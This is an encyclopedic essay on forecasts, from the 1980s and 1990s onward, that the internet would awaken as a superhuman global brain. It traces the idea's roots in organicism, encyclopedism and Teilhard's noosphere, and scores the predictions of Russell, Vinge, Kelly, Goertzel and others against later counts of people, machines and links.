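# Forecasts that the internet would awaken as a superhuman global brain

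## Where the idea of a global brain came from

The global brain is a single intelligence that the world's people, their computers and the links between them would supposedly form. In the 1980s and 1990s, some scientists, futurists and writers, including the British author Peter Russell and the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, predicted that the spread of computer networks could create such an intelligence, and that it would exceed any human mind. Machines with superhuman abilities in many fields did arrive, but they came mainly from companies, which made them in data centres by adjusting programs to fit huge quantities of text and images from the internet.

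Most of the ideas behind the prediction are older than computer networks. They came from Victorian sociology, a Jesuit's theory of evolution, schemes for indexing all human knowledge, and a Soviet computer scientist. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), Francis Heylighen sorts these ideas into three strands. Organicism is the view of society, or the whole planet, as a living body. Encyclopedism is the aim of creating a store of all knowledge that anyone can consult. Emergentism is the expectation that a new level of consciousness will arise above that of individual people.

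The phrase "global brain" therefore means different things to different authors. Organicists see the internet as the nerves of a body that already exists, encyclopedists see it as a memory, and emergentists see it as the tissue of a mind that will one day be aware. Fulfilling one of these visions is little evidence that the others will follow. Heylighen thinks that Wikipedia comes close to the encyclopedists' ideal but is "still far from an active, autonomous 'global brain'". He has a stake in the idea, since he co-founded a research circle called the Global Brain Group in 1996, and his history leads up to his own synthesis of the strands. His classification is useful without the synthesis, though some authors fit more than one category.

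### Society as an organism

The comparison of a society to a body goes back at least to Aristotle, and it has often served to defend the social order. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa is said to have calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that hands which revolt against the other organs destroy the whole body. In *The Social Organism* (1860), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer tried to make the comparison scientific. He complained that Plato and Hobbes had likened the state to a living thing but still supposed that people built it deliberately, like a watch. Spencer argued that societies grow without such a design. No ruler ordered Lancashire to make cotton or Staffordshire to make pottery. Each person looked for a living, and this produced a division of labour that supplied the whole country.

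Later writers called this emergence, when a whole shows behaviour that its parts do not show separately. The usual example is an ant colony, which builds a nest although no single ant has a plan of it. Biologists call such a colony a superorganism, a group of organisms so dependent on one another that the group behaves like one organism.

Spencer listed four similarities between societies and organisms. Both start small and grow, both become more complex as they grow, their parts come to depend on each other until none could live alone, and the whole outlives its parts. He also listed four differences, but argued against most of them. Societies have no fixed outward shape, but neither do many plants. A society's members are physically separate, as are the cells of some simple creatures. People move about, but a farm or a factory stays where it is. He accepted the fourth difference, that every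 member of a society can feel, while in an animal only one special tissue does.

In his 1860 essay, Spencer extended his comparison between a society and an animal to the nervous system in some detail. He likened the telegraph wires beside the railways to the great nerves that run beside the arteries in vertebrates. He compared Parliament to the cerebrum, because both receive only reports of distant conditions, weigh them against each other and leave the action to lower centres. The essay therefore hardly supports Heylighen's claim that Spencer, who had no concept of a global information network, failed to uncover any brain-like structure in society. But Spencer denied that society as a whole felt anything, writing that the community "has no corporate consciousness". From this he concluded that the parts of an animal may properly serve the animal, because it can be happy or miserable, but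 that citizens owe no such service to a society, which can be neither.

Sociologists largely dropped the analogy during the twentieth century. Marxists objected that it showed classes living in harmony, and free-market liberals objected that it treated people as cells. Thinkers outside sociology revived it, helped by photographs of the Earth from space and by James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which treats the planet as a living thing that regulates its own temperature and atmosphere. In 1978 James Grier Miller published a catalogue of the functions that any living system must perform, from processing resources to making decisions. Russell drew on it when he compared world society to an organism.

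### A universal store of knowledge

The encyclopedists wanted something more practical. Diderot and d'Alembert tried to collect the useful knowledge of their age in the *Encyclopédie* (1751–1772). By the end of the nineteenth century, there was too much knowledge for any set of volumes. The Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of what is now information science, designed a system of linked documents. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened and let anyone read any part of it on an individual screen from an armchair.

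In *World Brain*, the English novelist H. G. Wells (1938) collected talks and essays proposing a Permanent World Encyclopaedia. Its large staff would include specialised editors, who would correspond with every university and research institute, sort and summarise the material they received, and issue and continually revise a standard encyclopaedia of perhaps twenty to forty volumes. Shorter works for schools and homes would be based on it. Microfilm would let a student anywhere use a projector to examine an exact copy of any book or document. Wells told an American audience in 1937 that the organisation might take "the form of a network" and would "centralise mentally but perhaps not physically". Duplicates in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa would protect it from war. It would combine "the concentration of a craniate animal" (one with a skull) and "the diffused vitality of an amoeba".

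Much of this resembles the web, except for the central editors and their purpose. Wells was writing as dictators rose to power and universities, in his view, stood by and kept to their medieval traditions. He believed that people quarrelled largely because they did not know facts that others had already established, and that a common stock of facts would end by "dissolving human conflict into unity". He expected that almost no one would remain misinformed. People now have access to knowledge on roughly the scale he described, but it has not produced the agreement he expected.

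In the preface, Wells also called for "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself", which he contrasted with dictators, oligarchic parties and class rule. He was asking for a well-informed public opinion, and in his World Brain the editors and readers do the thinking. A later reader could easily mistake the phrase for a prediction that the network would wake up.

The proposals that followed Wells's relied on machines rather than filing and photography. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the memex, a device to help one person call up linked documents. Douglas Engelbart built the first true hypertext (text whose passages link directly to other texts) in the 1960s, and Ted Nelson planned a worldwide version that never got past rudimentary prototypes. The British scientist Tim Berners-Lee laid the foundation of the World Wide Web in 1991. His main innovation was to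 pair a simple format for linked documents with a universal scheme of addresses, so a page on one computer could link directly to a page on any other.

### The noosphere

The expectation of an awakening came chiefly from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest. Teilhard and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy introduced the word "noosphere", from the Greek for mind, for a layer of thought that covers the Earth above the layer of life, the biosphere. Teilhard connected the noosphere with what he called the law of complexity-consciousness, which holds that as living things evolve, they gain more parts and more connections between them, and become more conscious. He considered the human brain the highest point so far. But people were now forming connections between brains through trade and the exchange of ideas, and Teilhard expected consciousness to rise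 in the connected whole as well.

In a 1947 essay quoted by Heylighen, Teilhard wrote that every day made it "a little more impossible for us to act or think otherwise than collectively". *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in French in 1955, goes further, describing a "super-consciousness" in which the Earth's thinking layer would amount to "a single vast grain of thought on the cosmic scale". Teilhard saw this as a spiritual union. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works appeared only after his death.

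The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky took up the word "noosphere" and used it more soberly. He meant a stage in the history of the planet's surface when human thought and labour became a geological force. Open-cast mines are visible evidence of that force, and the claim doesn't imply a shared consciousness. Forecasters of the 1990s who wrote "noosphere" may have had either Vernadsky's meaning or the earlier one in mind.

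The weak point in Teilhard's argument is the step from single brains to a collection of brains. An animal's nervous system develops as a connected organ inside one body. Teilhard extended the pattern to millions of separate people without describing what would join them closely enough to make one mind. Heylighen similarly complains that emergentists in general do not explain how or why the new level would appear, and that they seem to assume more communication will be enough.

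### From cells to animals

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist, proposed something closer to a mechanism. *The Phenomenon of Science* (Turchin, 1977), whose title echoes Teilhard's, described evolution as a series of metasystem transitions. In each one, several systems of one type come under a new level of control and so become parts of a larger system.

The standard example is the origin of animals, which Principia Cybernetica Web, the online project that Turchin helped to found, divides into two steps. First, a cell multiplies and the copies stay together. Then signals develop that control the copies and make them act as one body. The cells usually then specialise, some becoming muscle and others gut. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Integration and differentiation* points out that the controlling organ also consists of modified cells, the nerve cells. Turchin stressed that the cells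 still take in nourishment and divide, and that this keeps the animal alive. The animal also gains behaviour that no single cell is capable of, such as chasing prey.

Turchin applied the formula repeatedly. In his account, control over the associations that a brain forms gave rise to human thinking, and control over thinking gave rise to culture. Human society is already a "super-being", with language as its nervous system and science as its brain. By his figures, population, production and science were growing at rates of roughly 1:2:4. He thought this was healthy, because in an evolving organism the muscles should outgrow the body and the brain should outgrow the muscles.

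Turchin then predicted the next transition. Some day, perhaps soon, human nervous systems would exchange information directly, and a higher system of control would have to arise over the joined network. He thought it more probable than not that individual minds would merge into "a single Supreme Soul", immortal in principle. He did not mention a computer network in this passage.

Turchin also saw ways the integration could fail. Ant societies are as tightly knit as bodies, but he thought they had developed no further because an ant has so little brain to contribute. People too might prove "unsuitable material for integration". He also feared a false version of the transition, the totalitarian state, which unites its citizens by suppressing them and so destroys the creativity that the higher level would need. He had first-hand experience of such a state. A Soviet publisher had accepted his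 book, but publication stopped when he got into trouble for defending human rights, and it first came out in New York.

A metasystem transition requires more than Teilhard's law does, because something has to control the connected parts. Biologists who study such transitions find them rare, and the usual obstacle is free riders, members that benefit from cooperation but contribute nothing. The problem persists even within animals' bodies. Prosocial World (2019), an organisation that applies evolutionary theory to human groups, notes that multicellular bodies still get cancer after hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

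Heylighen accepts that humanity is not yet a superorganism. In 1995, he and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that pressure to conform could keep free riders in check, and that communication technology would spread this effect worldwide. Because a majority can settle on a bad rule, they also proposed that groups with more cooperative rules outcompete the rest. This works as long as there are many groups, but a single worldwide group would have no rivals, and it is unclear from the theory what would correct a bad rule in that case.

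### How much network there was

The forecasters made their predictions when the network was still small. In 1982, when Russell popularized the phrase "global brain", the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, and the networks attached to it had about 235 hosts (computers with their own network address). Most belonged to American universities, laboratories and military sites. A survey by the engineer Mark Lottor found about 1.3 million hosts in January 1993, the year of Vinge's best-known forecast. That June, Matthew Gray, a student at MIT, counted only about 130 websites.

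In 1996, Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed a web that would learn from its users. That January, Lottor found about 9.5 million hosts, and there were perhaps 100,000 websites. Around one person in a hundred used the internet, mostly in rich countries and often over a telephone line. But its rapid growth impressed people. The number of hosts had grown sevenfold in three years and had, on average, more than doubled every year since 1982.

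## What was forecast, by whom and by when

At least eight authors or pairs of authors forecast a global brain between 1982 and 1999, but only two said when the mind itself would arrive. Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, whether through the internet or by another route. The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected the internet to start thinking within five to twenty years. The others gave no date, or dated something easier to count, such as the number of machines on the network. The forecasters also disagreed about what would wake up. Peter Russell thought it would be humanity, with computers carrying its messages, while Goertzel thought it would be the web, with people outside it at first.

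### Russell's awakening Earth

Russell came to the idea through computing and meditation. As a postgraduate at Cambridge in 1970, he used one computer to send commands to another through a cable three inches thick. His book appeared in 1982 under two titles, which he explains in his *Preface* to the third edition, dated January 2007. His British publisher liked *The Awakening Earth*, while his American publisher had test-marketed *The Global Brain* and thought it would sell better. Russell considered collective awakening the book's central theme.

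The cover text of Russell (1982) said that humanity "may be about to make a quantum leap" comparable to the origin of life. Russell based this partly on the world's population approaching the number of nerve cells in the human cortex. He also found that world society had 18 of the 19 features that living systems share, lacking only reproduction. In the 1990s he told colleagues that the book had said a new level of evolution "might" emerge once the global network became as complex as a human nervous system. He thought this level would be as far beyond consciousness as consciousness is beyond the life of a simple organism, so he did not want to call it consciousness.

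The evidence that the first edition contained a deadline is weak. One reader, who heard Russell speak soon after publication, wrote about the book long afterwards on the website of Peace Child the Musical. The reader recalled that Russell had expected New Age thinking to bring about the awakening "in our lifetimes", and added that it had not.

*The Global Brain and the Evolution of the WWW* is Russell's revision of a chapter of the book, with figures up to 1994. In it he wrote that the world's telecommunications network "could equal the brain in complexity by the year 2000" if data-processing capacity kept doubling every two and a half years. He cited John McNulty, a British computer consultant, who judged that the network in 1975 was no more complex than a pea-sized piece of brain.

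Twenty-five years allow ten doublings, which multiply the starting figure by about a thousand. A brain has the volume of a few thousand peas, so on these assumptions the network would have matched the brain a few years after 2000. The assumptions are less reliable than the arithmetic, because processing capacity and complexity are different things. Russell's date is also for a network as complex as a brain, which would not necessarily be awake.

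In *Towards a Global Brain*, a later version of the same chapter, written after the internet had passed a billion users, he dropped the year 2000 and gave no new date. He expected search engines, software agents and expert systems to produce a web that could "learn and think for itself". In the ending, about people becoming the nerve cells of a global brain, he changed the description of the brain from "awakened" to "awakening".

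In January 2007 Russell wrote in a preface that the global brain he had predicted "has today become a reality", citing email, search engines, video chat, online shops and virtual worlds. This is fair as a claim about communications, since he had seen the importance of networks before most people had used one. But he closed the preface with the hope that the global brain may yet "awaken to its global heart", so the awakening, his original theme, had not yet happened.

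### Vinge's four routes

The most careful of the forecasts, and the one with the clearest dates, is a talk that Vinge gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. He called this event the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence exists and old forecasts stop working. He listed four ways in which it might come about:

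- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "may 'wake up' as a superhumanly intelligent entity".
- The connection between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge said that superhuman intelligence would come, but he said only that networks "may" wake up. He was more confident that it would come than that any one route would lead to it, and he gave the number of possible routes as a reason for his confidence.

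Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. The window covers all four of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence together. If a company built a superhuman machine in 2025, his date would be right even if the internet had never awakened.

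Vinge based his forecast window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which every route except the biological one depended. At an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if the minority was right, the singularity might never happen. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

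Vinge's favourite route was intelligence amplification, which means reaching higher intelligence by improving people's tools and connections. He thought it "very likely" that this would be much easier than building a separate machine mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human being. Engineers who started from people would not first have to find out what a mind is. He suggested several projects, including chess tournaments for teams of one human and one computer, interfaces that free people from their desks, and office networks that turn a group of colleagues into a "combination organism".

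The last project Vinge listed that a computer science department could take up was using the worldwide internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought this was moving fastest of everything on the list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was that system administrators already relied on the "group mind" of USENET, a worldwide collection of discussion groups, and he believed that the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity without it. This shows only that people solved technical problems faster by asking one another. Vinge extrapolated from it to a superhuman entity by assuming that connections, storage and computing speed would all keep growing.

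In a passage about how the singularity would feel, Vinge imagined researchers caught by surprise, protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". If networks had by then spread into everyday objects, he added, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". In this account the breakthrough happens in a laboratory and the network only spreads its effects, but a person living through it might not be able to tell it from an internet that woke by itself.

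### How Vinge's internet route changed

Vinge kept the same dates for the rest of the decade and beyond, but his description of the internet route varied. In his lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) asked what would follow if the internet attained "unquestioned life and intelligence". Later in the same notes he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", a much lower standard that people had met before the internet existed.

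In 1993 Vernor Vinge forecast that the network would wake up. In 2008 he set a less demanding test, one that depended on someone's judgment, in an essay for *The Singularity*, a special report of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with articles by Glenn Zorpette, John Horgan and others. He now had five scenarios, because he had separated the internet from what he called Digital Gaia, a mind made of the tiny processors embedded in ordinary objects. In the Internet Scenario, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, humanity with its networks, computers and databases becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being".

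Vinge still expected the singularity by 2030, barring catastrophe. But he thought that, of the five scenarios, a pure Internet Scenario was the most likely to leave people arguing about whether it had happened, because there might be no explicit sign of a superhuman player. He was responding to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, who had suggested in the same issue that an artificial general intelligence might already exist on Google's servers without anyone's knowledge. Brooks had asked Google's Peter Norvig about this in 2007, and Norvig had replied that the company had seen no unexpected behaviour emerging from its network.

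In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) told a conference of AI researchers that his schedule had not changed. He still listed "Computer Networks plus Humanity" as a possible route to superhuman intelligence, but he added a limit he had not mentioned in 1993. Networks could only ever join a few billion people, however good they became, whereas the machines had far more room to grow. Even on the internet route, he now expected most of the later growth to come from the machines.

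### Minds without a deadline

*Metaman* (1993), by the American biologist Gregory Stock, has no deadline because Stock believed the organism it describes was already alive. He saw people as its cells, libraries as its memory, transport as its nervous system and the mass media as its consciousness. He expected it to grow faster, draw people and machines together, control floods and famines, and perhaps soon reproduce by spreading into space. Reviewers objected that he had gathered facts that suited him and ignored opposing forces. One, Patric Hedlund, pointed to the wars then under way in Yugoslavia. The book is closer to a new description of modern society than to a forecast, and it is hard to think of an event that could have proved Stock wrong.

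The journalist Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired* magazine, was more cautious about whether the mind existed but made bolder claims about how strange it would be. In two neighbouring passages from his book *Out of Control* (1994), held in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, he wrote that "there is a sense in which" a global mind emerges in a network culture, uniting telephones, computers and human brains. People would be unaware of its thoughts, since in Kelly's view no part of a mind can grasp what the whole mind is doing. The mind would have no central "I" and no headquarters, and people would search for ever for what made it coherent without finding it.

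Kelly may have been right that a nerve cell does not know what the brain is thinking, but his comparison leaves no ordinary way to check whether a global mind exists. If the parts can never observe the mind and it has no centre to examine, a world with Kelly's global mind looks the same from inside as a world without it.

Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, defined the global brain as a self-organised system in which people and computers together process information at a higher level than individuals can. They wanted to count computers as participants, whereas Russell had treated them as links between people. They predicted that the network would change state suddenly once it passed a threshold, which would depend on the number of nodes, the number of connections per node, the kind of connections, and how busy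 they were. They gave no value for any of these factors and no date for the change.

By analogy with recordings of electrical activity in the brain, they expected short bursts of synchronised activity on the internet and traffic that varied over a wider range of frequencies as the system matured. They admitted that it was unclear what "synchronous activity" would mean on a network. It might show up in graphs of usage, or as coincidences between ideas and events in politics and science, though such coincidences can be found almost anywhere. They left open whether any kind of self-awareness would emerge and whether people could sense the global brain.

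Their practical hopes were for better models of crises. They imagined a simulation of the war in Bosnia with a separate simplified decision-maker for each of 18.2 million Bosnians, Croats and Serbs, fed with news and opinion polls from the network. They wrote of the global brain's "existing capabilities", so the term covered a tool that researchers could begin to use in 1995 as well as an entity that might one day be aware of itself.

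Mayer-Kress and Barczys came closest to giving a date in a footnote, where they wrote that the number of internet users was growing by 90% a year and that at this rate everyone would be online by 2001. They called this a linear extrapolation, though the date depends on compound growth. Russell, looking at similar growth in the mid-1990s, saw that the number of users had to level off, because yearly doubling would soon bring in more people than could afford a computer. In 2005 Kelly put the number of users at a billion, about one person in six.

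Christian Huitema, a network researcher at the French institute INRIA, made a prediction in 1995 that survives only in paraphrase, in a report from the newsletter *Tech Europe* preserved by Elon University. According to the report, he suggested around the time of a telecommunications fair in Geneva that the internet "could enable a million human brains to interconnect" and form a kind of planetary superbrain. Russell estimated that the internet had forty million users in 1994, so if a million connected people were enough, the superbrain should have existed already.

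Huitema also forecast that 12 billion machines, from heart devices to car brakes, would be on the internet by 2020. This is the only part of his forecast with a year, and it concerns equipment. Car brakes can send data to a network without adding any thought to it, so even a count of exactly 12 billion would not make the superbrain any more certain.

### Minds to be built

Unlike Stock or Kelly, Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen were experimenting with software, so their idea could fail a test. Their 1996 proposal was a design for a web whose links learn from use. Heylighen expected the web to bring about the metasystem transition that Turchin had predicted, but they set no date for it. In his later history of the subject, Heylighen defined the global brain as a "metaphor" for the intelligent network of people and their communication technologies, a definition that, unlike the expected transition,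 cannot be overdue.

Goertzel made the most specific forecast. Writing between about 1997 and 1999, he distinguished a "global Web mind" from Russell's idea, which he called a "global societal mind". The web mind would at first be separate from human beings, who would talk to it through their terminals or virtual reality headsets. He put this first phase "five to twenty years" away, which gives a range from about 2002 to 2019. He conjectured that people would later fuse with it, either by changing their bodies or by doing so much of their work and leisure online that their habits became part of its memory.

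Goertzel had a commercial interest in the forecast. His company, IntelliGenesis, was developing Webmind, a system of cooperating software agents that he thought could create the web mind. He expected intelligence to emerge from the way the system's parts organised themselves once programmers had written and installed them.

Kelly returned to the subject in *We Are the Web* (2005), ten years after the stock market flotation of Netscape, an early maker of web browsers. He began by admitting that he and his colleagues at *Wired* had misjudged the web in 1995. They had expected something like television with 5,000 channels and had not foreseen that ordinary users would make most of the material. He then predicted in some detail what 2015 would be like.

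Kelly predicted that by that year the world's computers, phones, sensors and people would form a single "Machine" with enough complexity "to begin to learn". It would foresee faults in its own lines and avoid them. Its immune system would remove spam, viruses and attacks as soon as they appeared. Desktop operating systems would hardly matter, because the web would be "the only OS worth coding for". Many people would feel lobotomized when cut off from the Machine. Kelly compared the number of parts in the Machine with the number in a brain. He also reported that Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, now expected the first real AI to emerge from the global network rather than a stand-alone computer.

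Some of Kelly's more concrete predictions had not come true by 2015. Spam and viruses were still widespread, and programmers still wrote separate software for Windows, iPhones and Android phones. His prediction that people would come to depend on the Machine was more accurate, since many people by then felt lost without a phone. But that prediction was about human habits and could come true whether or not the Machine had learned anything.

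The table sets the forecasts side by side.

| Forecaster | Year | What would awaken | Deadline | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1982 | Humanity, linked by telecommunications | None firm; his mid-1990s revision has the network matching a brain in complexity by 2000 | "May be about to"; the date holds only if growth continues |
| Stock | 1993 | Humanity and its technology, as one organism | None; already alive | Few |
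| Vinge | 1993 | Networks and their users, as one of four routes | 2005 to 2030, for any route | "May"; the singularity might never happen |
| Kelly | 1994 | A global mind of computers, telephones and brains | None | "There is a sense in which"; people could not observe it |
| Mayer-Kress and Barczys | 1995 | A self-organised network of people and computers | None; a sudden change past an unstated threshold | Self-awareness left as a question |
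| Huitema | 1995 | A superbrain of a million connected people | None; 12 billion connected machines by 2020 | "Could"; known only in paraphrase |
| Heylighen and Bollen | 1996 | A web with links that learn | None | A design to be tried out |
| Goertzel | 1997–1999 | The web, and later the web fused with humanity | Five to twenty years | Presented openly as speculation |
| Kelly | 2005 | A planet-wide "Machine" including its users | 2015 | Few |

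### A fungus, a cancer and a question of sanity

Most discussion of these ideas took place among people who already accepted them. The Global Brain Group's mailing list admitted only those who had published on the emergence of intelligence on the web, and Goertzel was struck by how little its members disagreed. The entry requirement explains this more simply than his own interpretation, which was that everyone who thought seriously about the question reached much the same conclusion.

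*Wired* mocked the idea in 1996 with a spoof interview with Dr Viermenhouk, an invented scientist who ridiculed Heylighen for supposing that people would have to plug their nerves into a super-brain. Viermenhouk said the superorganism already existed, because language connected its members well enough and they had become too specialised to live apart from it. Bill Gates, he said, would die within four days if left on the African grassland. But he did not think the superorganism improved on its members. He found individual people intriguing and spiritual, and likened the whole to a large and very stupid fungus that could only eat and grow, and would die when the food ran out.

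Russell, Stock and Kelly all moved easily from the fact that people depend on one another to the idea that the whole must be wiser than they are. The parts of a fungus are also connected, but that has not made the fungus intelligent.

Heylighen took the piece in good humour, but Turchin did not. He told the group that it was a lampoon and that its author was probably outraged by the idea of linking brains directly. He believed that the author spoke for the majority and that global brain theorists should prepare to upset most people. Turchin saw such links as a way to bring human beings closer together, as spiritual traditions had long tried to do. His reply discussed the author's motives but not the fungus.

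On the same list, Russell said he was sure that a global brain was developing, but asked whether it would be sane or insane. He compared human society to a cancer, which destroys itself by growing at the expense of the body it lives in. He blamed the self-centred thinking of individuals, which he thought technology would not cure. This had also become the message of his book. In *Foreword*, which introduces the later editions, Ferguson singled out Russell's call to make sure that the global brain is sane.

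Gottfried Mayer-Kress answered that a global brain could not, by definition, be a cancer, because it would be a coherent structure and a cancer is a breakdown of coherence. He thought that with strong enough communication, each part would see that it did better by supporting the whole. With a global brain, he expected, China would recognise that it was better not to introduce private cars on a large scale, and Brazil would find it profitable to keep its rainforest. China has since become the world's largest car market, so in his own example better communication has not yet produced the coherence he expected.

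Goertzel regarded a web mind's sanity as an engineering problem. He thought engineers could repair its faults as they appeared, which doctors can rarely do with a brain. But he worried that the most profitable web mind might not be the sanest, and that commercial pressure would then lead companies to choose the profitable one.

Paulo Garrido, writing on a related mailing list, rejected the goal itself. He argued that society should be a tool that gives individuals more power and freedom, whereas an organism has to restrict the freedom of its parts. He added that if human society ever became an organism with a brain, people should probably kill it. Vinge had made a similar concession in 1993, writing that even an internet that woke up "along with all mankind" could look like a nightmare.

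### Five claims to score

The forecasts bundle together several claims that could turn out true or false independently. Five of them can be separated and scored.

1. Superhuman ability would appear. Organised groups have always been able to do things that no single person can, so the ability has to go beyond what such groups could manage without the network. Otherwise Vinge's remark that humanity is already wiser than any human settles the matter in advance.

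2. It would belong to one unified entity. Kelly's objection to looking for a headquarters is reasonable, because brains do not have one either. But the parts would have to act together as a single agent, and a large number of separate systems that happen to share cables would not qualify.

3. It would arise without anyone designing it. Vinge's "wake up" and the sudden change of state in Mayer-Kress and Barczys both imply this. Goertzel, and Heylighen and Bollen, claimed less, since they intended to write software from which the intelligence would then emerge.

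4. It would consist of networks and their users. This separates the global brain from Vinge's first route, the superhuman computer. A machine that people merely reach through the internet fails the test, just as a library does not become part of the telephone system when someone rings it up.

5. It would arrive on time. Goertzel's range ran out in about 2019 and Kelly's picture was of 2015. Vinge's window stays open until the end of 2030, but it can close successfully without any help from the internet route.

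## Whether enough connected machines make a mind

The simplest mechanism the forecasters proposed was growth. A mind would emerge once enough people or computers had joined the network and their connections were dense enough. Peter Russell put the number of units needed at about ten billion.

### The ten-billion argument

Russell wrote that a simple bacterium is alive, although none of its roughly ten billion atoms is, and that the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, contains about ten billion nerve cells that together think. He inferred that a new level of organisation tends to appear when about ten billion units become tightly but flexibly coupled. The world's population was approaching ten billion and telecommunications were coupling people together, so he concluded that humanity should be close to the next level.

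Gottfried Mayer-Kress and Cathleen Barczys repeated this argument in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, when the world's population was 5.7 billion. They considered this close enough to the threshold because it was within a factor of ten and rising.

Russell thought a global brain would need organisation and connectivity as well as large numbers, according to the reader's summary on the website of Peace Child the Musical. In *Towards a Global Brain* he compared humanity to the brain of an embryo. Starting eight weeks after conception, nerve cells multiply by many millions an hour for about five weeks. Then the multiplication slows and the cells begin to connect, until some adult cells have direct links to as many as a quarter of a million others. Russell thought humanity was passing from the first phase to the second, because population growth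 was slowing while communications spread.

The figure of ten billion is questionable. Mayer-Kress and Barczys point out in a footnote that Russell left water out of his count of atoms. The gut bacterium *E. coli* also holds some 40 billion water molecules, which add 120 billion atoms at three atoms each. A typical human cell has roughly a hundred trillion atoms. More recent counts put the human cortex at about 16 billion nerve cells and the whole brain at about 86 billion.

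Other cases count against the rule itself. The roundworm *C. elegans* has fewer than a thousand body cells, 302 of them nerve cells, yet it finds food and learns to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. So the step from cells to animals doesn't need ten billion cells. Ant colonies behave as superorganisms with only thousands or millions of members. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion nerve cells in its cortex, more than twice the human number, but nobody concludes that it is twice as intelligent.

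P2P Foundation's *Ten Billion Treshold for Evolutionary Leaps in Cooperation Capacity*, a later restatement of the argument, cites as support bacterial colonies a few centimetres across that contain hundreds of billions of interconnected members. But these colonies passed the ten-billion threshold long ago without becoming anything more than colonies of bacteria.

### Counting people, machines and pages

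In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people, and United Nations demographers expect ten billion around 2060. About six billion people use the internet. Industry estimates of connected devices vary with the definition, but most now exceed twenty billion. Whether the network has passed Russell's threshold depends on what counts as a unit. Russell counted people, and there are still too few. Mayer-Kress and Barczys also counted computers, so by their count the network has enough units.

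The allowance of a factor of ten makes the test even looser. World population passed one billion soon after 1800, so with that allowance humanity had enough people before the telegraph, whereas without it humanity will not have enough for another generation.

Kevin Kelly's 2005 article instead treated the web's 600 billion pages as nerve cells and the links between them as synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other. Kelly counted about a trillion links and thought the brain had a hundred times as many synapses, but he noted that the brain, unlike the web, was not doubling in size every few years. A hundredfold increase takes just under seven doublings, so if the web doubled every two or three years, it would have caught up with the brain between about 2018 and 2025.

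Kelly then counted another way. The world had a billion personal computers with about a billion transistors each, or a quintillion transistors in all (a one followed by eighteen zeros). On this count, his planet-wide Machine was already more complex than a brain. He added that it had passed the processing speed the inventor Ray Kurzweil had calculated as the threshold for intelligence.

| Count | When forecast | Late 2026, roughly | Threshold | Passed? |
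|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7 billion (1994) | 8.3 billion | 10 billion | No |
| Internet users | 40 million (1994) | 6 billion | 10 billion | No |
| Connected machines | 1.3 million hosts (1993) | Over 20 billion devices | 10 billion | Yes |
| Links between web pages | 1 trillion (2005) | No reliable count | 100 trillion | Unknown |
| Transistors | 1 quintillion, in PCs (2005) | Far more | Kelly's estimate for a brain | Yes, by 2005 |

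Kelly's units, web pages and computers, are not comparable with the parts of a brain. A web page does nothing until somebody opens it, whereas a nerve cell constantly receives signals and responds to them. The billion computers of 2005 were mostly idle or busy with unrelated jobs.

The transistor count has since become easy to match. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the world's AI chips have the computing power of 15.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so 15.7 million of them would have more than a quintillion, as many as all the personal computers in Kelly's planetary Machine. Such chips run today's most capable AI systems only because engineers load particular programs onto them.

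### Signs of a brain on the network

Besides counting, Mayer-Kress and Barczys used what physiologists knew about brains to list the features that a developing global brain should show. Several of these features have appeared.

One was an equivalent of cell assemblies, groups of nerve cells that learning has altered to respond together to a particular stimulus. On the network, these would be groups of users who became active when news arrived of a crisis they cared about. Groups of users now respond this way within minutes of an earthquake or coup. This is good evidence that the internet lets interested people find each other faster than they did by telephone and newspaper.

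Another was associative memory, the ability to recover a large memory from a small cue, as when a smell brings back a whole afternoon. Mayer-Kress and Barczys imagined a question that only one person in the world could answer. If everyone knew between ten and a hundred people, five to ten phone calls from acquaintance to acquaintance could reach that person, since a hundred to the fifth power is ten billion. They expected web links to work the same way. People can now find most published answers in a second, though usually through an index that a search company keeps in its data centres.

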